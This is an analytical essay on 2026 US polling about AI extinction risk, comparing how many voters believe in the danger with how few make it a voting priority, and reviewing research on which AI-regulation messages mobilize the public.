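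These figures imply that most of the worried people favoured action. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 14% did not support the safety standards. Even if everyone in that 14% was worried, 59% of the sample would be both worried and in favour, which is about four-fifths of the worried (59/73). By the same reasoning, at least two-thirds of the worried wanted companies to stop or slow down (50/73).

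Other polls found less support for slowing AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, found that 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. In Politico's poll, reported by The Blaze, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Since 63% of the same sample saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, at least 15% saw such a risk but did not favour a pause. Trump voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, and Harris voters by 58% to 28%.

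CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. This is compatible with the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll, who chose a halt only until a safety evaluation. Most people in the CBS poll also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between the two priorities, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

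Support for these measures doesn't always come from a fear of extinction. Someone might want slower development to keep her job, and none of the proposals, as reported, mentions human survival. The answers show that most people who fear for human survival consider regulation worthwhile, but they don't show what those people would give up for it.

### The same gap for other dangers

AI's low priority would be evidence of the absurdity heuristic only if people gave higher priority to less strange dangers that they also thought could end humanity. The best test would be to ask the same voters how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are to cause extinction, and then which issues matter most to them. Without such a poll, one can combine separate surveys to estimate the smallest possible gap between belief in a risk and the priority given to it.

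Far more people must believe that nuclear war could cause human extinction than consider it the top issue. In April 2023, 70% of Americans told YouGov that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the Associated Press's election poll, about 70% of voters named the economy or democracy as the top issue. Assuming belief in nuclear extinction had not changed since 2023, at least 40% of voters would have thought it at least somewhat likely but named another issue, even if everyone else had named nuclear war. That is 57% of those who thought extinction likely (40/70), and the real share must be much higher because voters named other issues too. Some people who cared most about the Iran war may have been afraid of nuclear weapons, so a danger can also influence votes when voters name a different issue.

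Climate change shows a gap between belief in a risk and its priority even when voters can rate every issue separately. Gallup asked 1,057 registered voters by telephone about 11 issues between 1 and 19 October 2026. UA.News' *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections* reports that climate change came last, with 29% calling it extremely important, against 50% each for the economy and health care. In 2023, YouGov found that 53% thought climate change at least somewhat likely to end humanity. If that is still true, at least 45% of those people (24/53) did not call it extremely important to their vote. Party probably has a lot to do with this, since Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Climate change has been in the news for decades, so strangeness can't be the main reason.

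People can also hold strong opinions about an ordinary issue without making it a priority. Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community, but only 30% of Gallup's voters called data center construction extremely important, according to EconoTimes. If the two samples are comparable, at least 58% of opponents (42/72) did not rate the issue that highly. In the CBS exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area, but Republicans still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Opponents as a whole, however, leaned towards the Democrats.

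So the gap between believing in a danger and making it a priority also exists for dangers that don't sound absurd. It may still be wider for AI, because these minimum figures come from different samples and "at least somewhat likely" is an easier threshold to meet than "likely". None of these midterm reports gives a figure for pandemics. If a poll like The Argument's found that only 60% of people who expected a nuclear war to end humanity left it out of their top two issues, the 93% for AI would need a special explanation. One possibility would be that extinction caused by AI sounds absurd.

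### Why belief may not become a priority

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, an idea close to normalcy bias. He compares this to the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which had protected abortion rights. Overturning it was already unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. The Argument's poll also found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which the magazine describes as the two most exposed to AI. Experience may have made the danger real to voters, or they may simply have judged those jobs to be at greater risk.

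Distance in time could produce the same result without any bias. The question, as Jain reports it, had no deadline. Suppose a voter puts the chance of extinction at 30% over the next century, with the same risk every year. The chance during a two-year Congress is then about 0.7% (1 − 0.7^0.02), so she may put more immediate problems, such as paying her rent, first. But 0.7% is still a very large risk of everybody dying, so distance justifies a low priority only if she thinks Congress can safely deal with the problem later.

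A voter may also think that her vote makes no difference to the risk of extinction. An issue helps people choose between candidates only when the candidates differ on it and the winner could do something about it. In September, The Straits Times saw little chance of quick action, with President Trump in favour of fast development and the House in recess until November. Voters can hope to keep a data center out of their town, which may be why data centers featured in campaigns more than extinction did. But data centers are also nearby and visible, so the exit polls can't show whether extinction mattered less to voters because they felt powerless over it or because it seemed remote.

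The Argument found that the 27% who called extinction likely chose their top issues much as other voters did, which is what we would expect if many of them had answered without much thought. Shallow agreement with the pollster is a serious possibility, but it is less likely to explain all the support for action, because a tendency to say yes doesn't favor either option when people must choose between safety and staying ahead. Respondents might sincerely want caution about AI and still have given little thought to extinction.

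Answers to questions about important issues partly reflect current events, whatever people fear in the long run. The Iran war began only in 2026, and by October 47% of voters polled by Gallup called it extremely important.

People may also dismiss the risk as absurd, especially by ignoring it because believing it would change nothing for them, which the Practical Ethics blog called practical silliness. But anyone who takes this view has to explain why at least four-fifths of the people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival also supported safety standards.

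### Whether extinction messages mobilize people

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues (the first two authors work at the foundation) argue that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy, so general support for regulation has little effect. They think campaigners should respond by talking about jobs and children instead of extinction.

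To find out which messages might change this, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to find the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

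Jobs did best, children also did well, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the results section says that it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method measures only relative appeal, because even someone who found all 18 messages moving would have had to call some of them the least compelling. The test had no control group that saw no message, and the researchers did not count how many people went on to sign anything. Even the winning theme may not lead to action, since people in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

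Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a different set might have scored better or worse. A single message sharply lowered the mental health theme's average, for example. It described an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, and without it the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

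The paper's explanation for why extinction messages did badly is also weaker than its ranking of the messages. If people reject extinction messages because they avoid thinking about death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too, but they did moderately well. People in the focus groups repeatedly brought up cases in which teenagers had died, and the children theme ranked near the top. Lack of personal experience fits these results better than fear of death does. The paper also reports that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news stories about suicides linked to AI became prominent. Searching takes much less effort than protesting, but people did it without a pollster asking.

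ControlAI's success with British lawmakers suggests that the results may not apply to every audience. A campaign aimed at a few hundred legislators doesn't need a message that outperforms one about jobs in a national survey.

Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge a case that seems to count against their argument. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about mass death in a nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy. They reply that wartime memories made the film effective. If so, extinction messages about AI might work better after a smaller AI disaster. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's poll with Jain, worries that it will take a crisis to make voters care.
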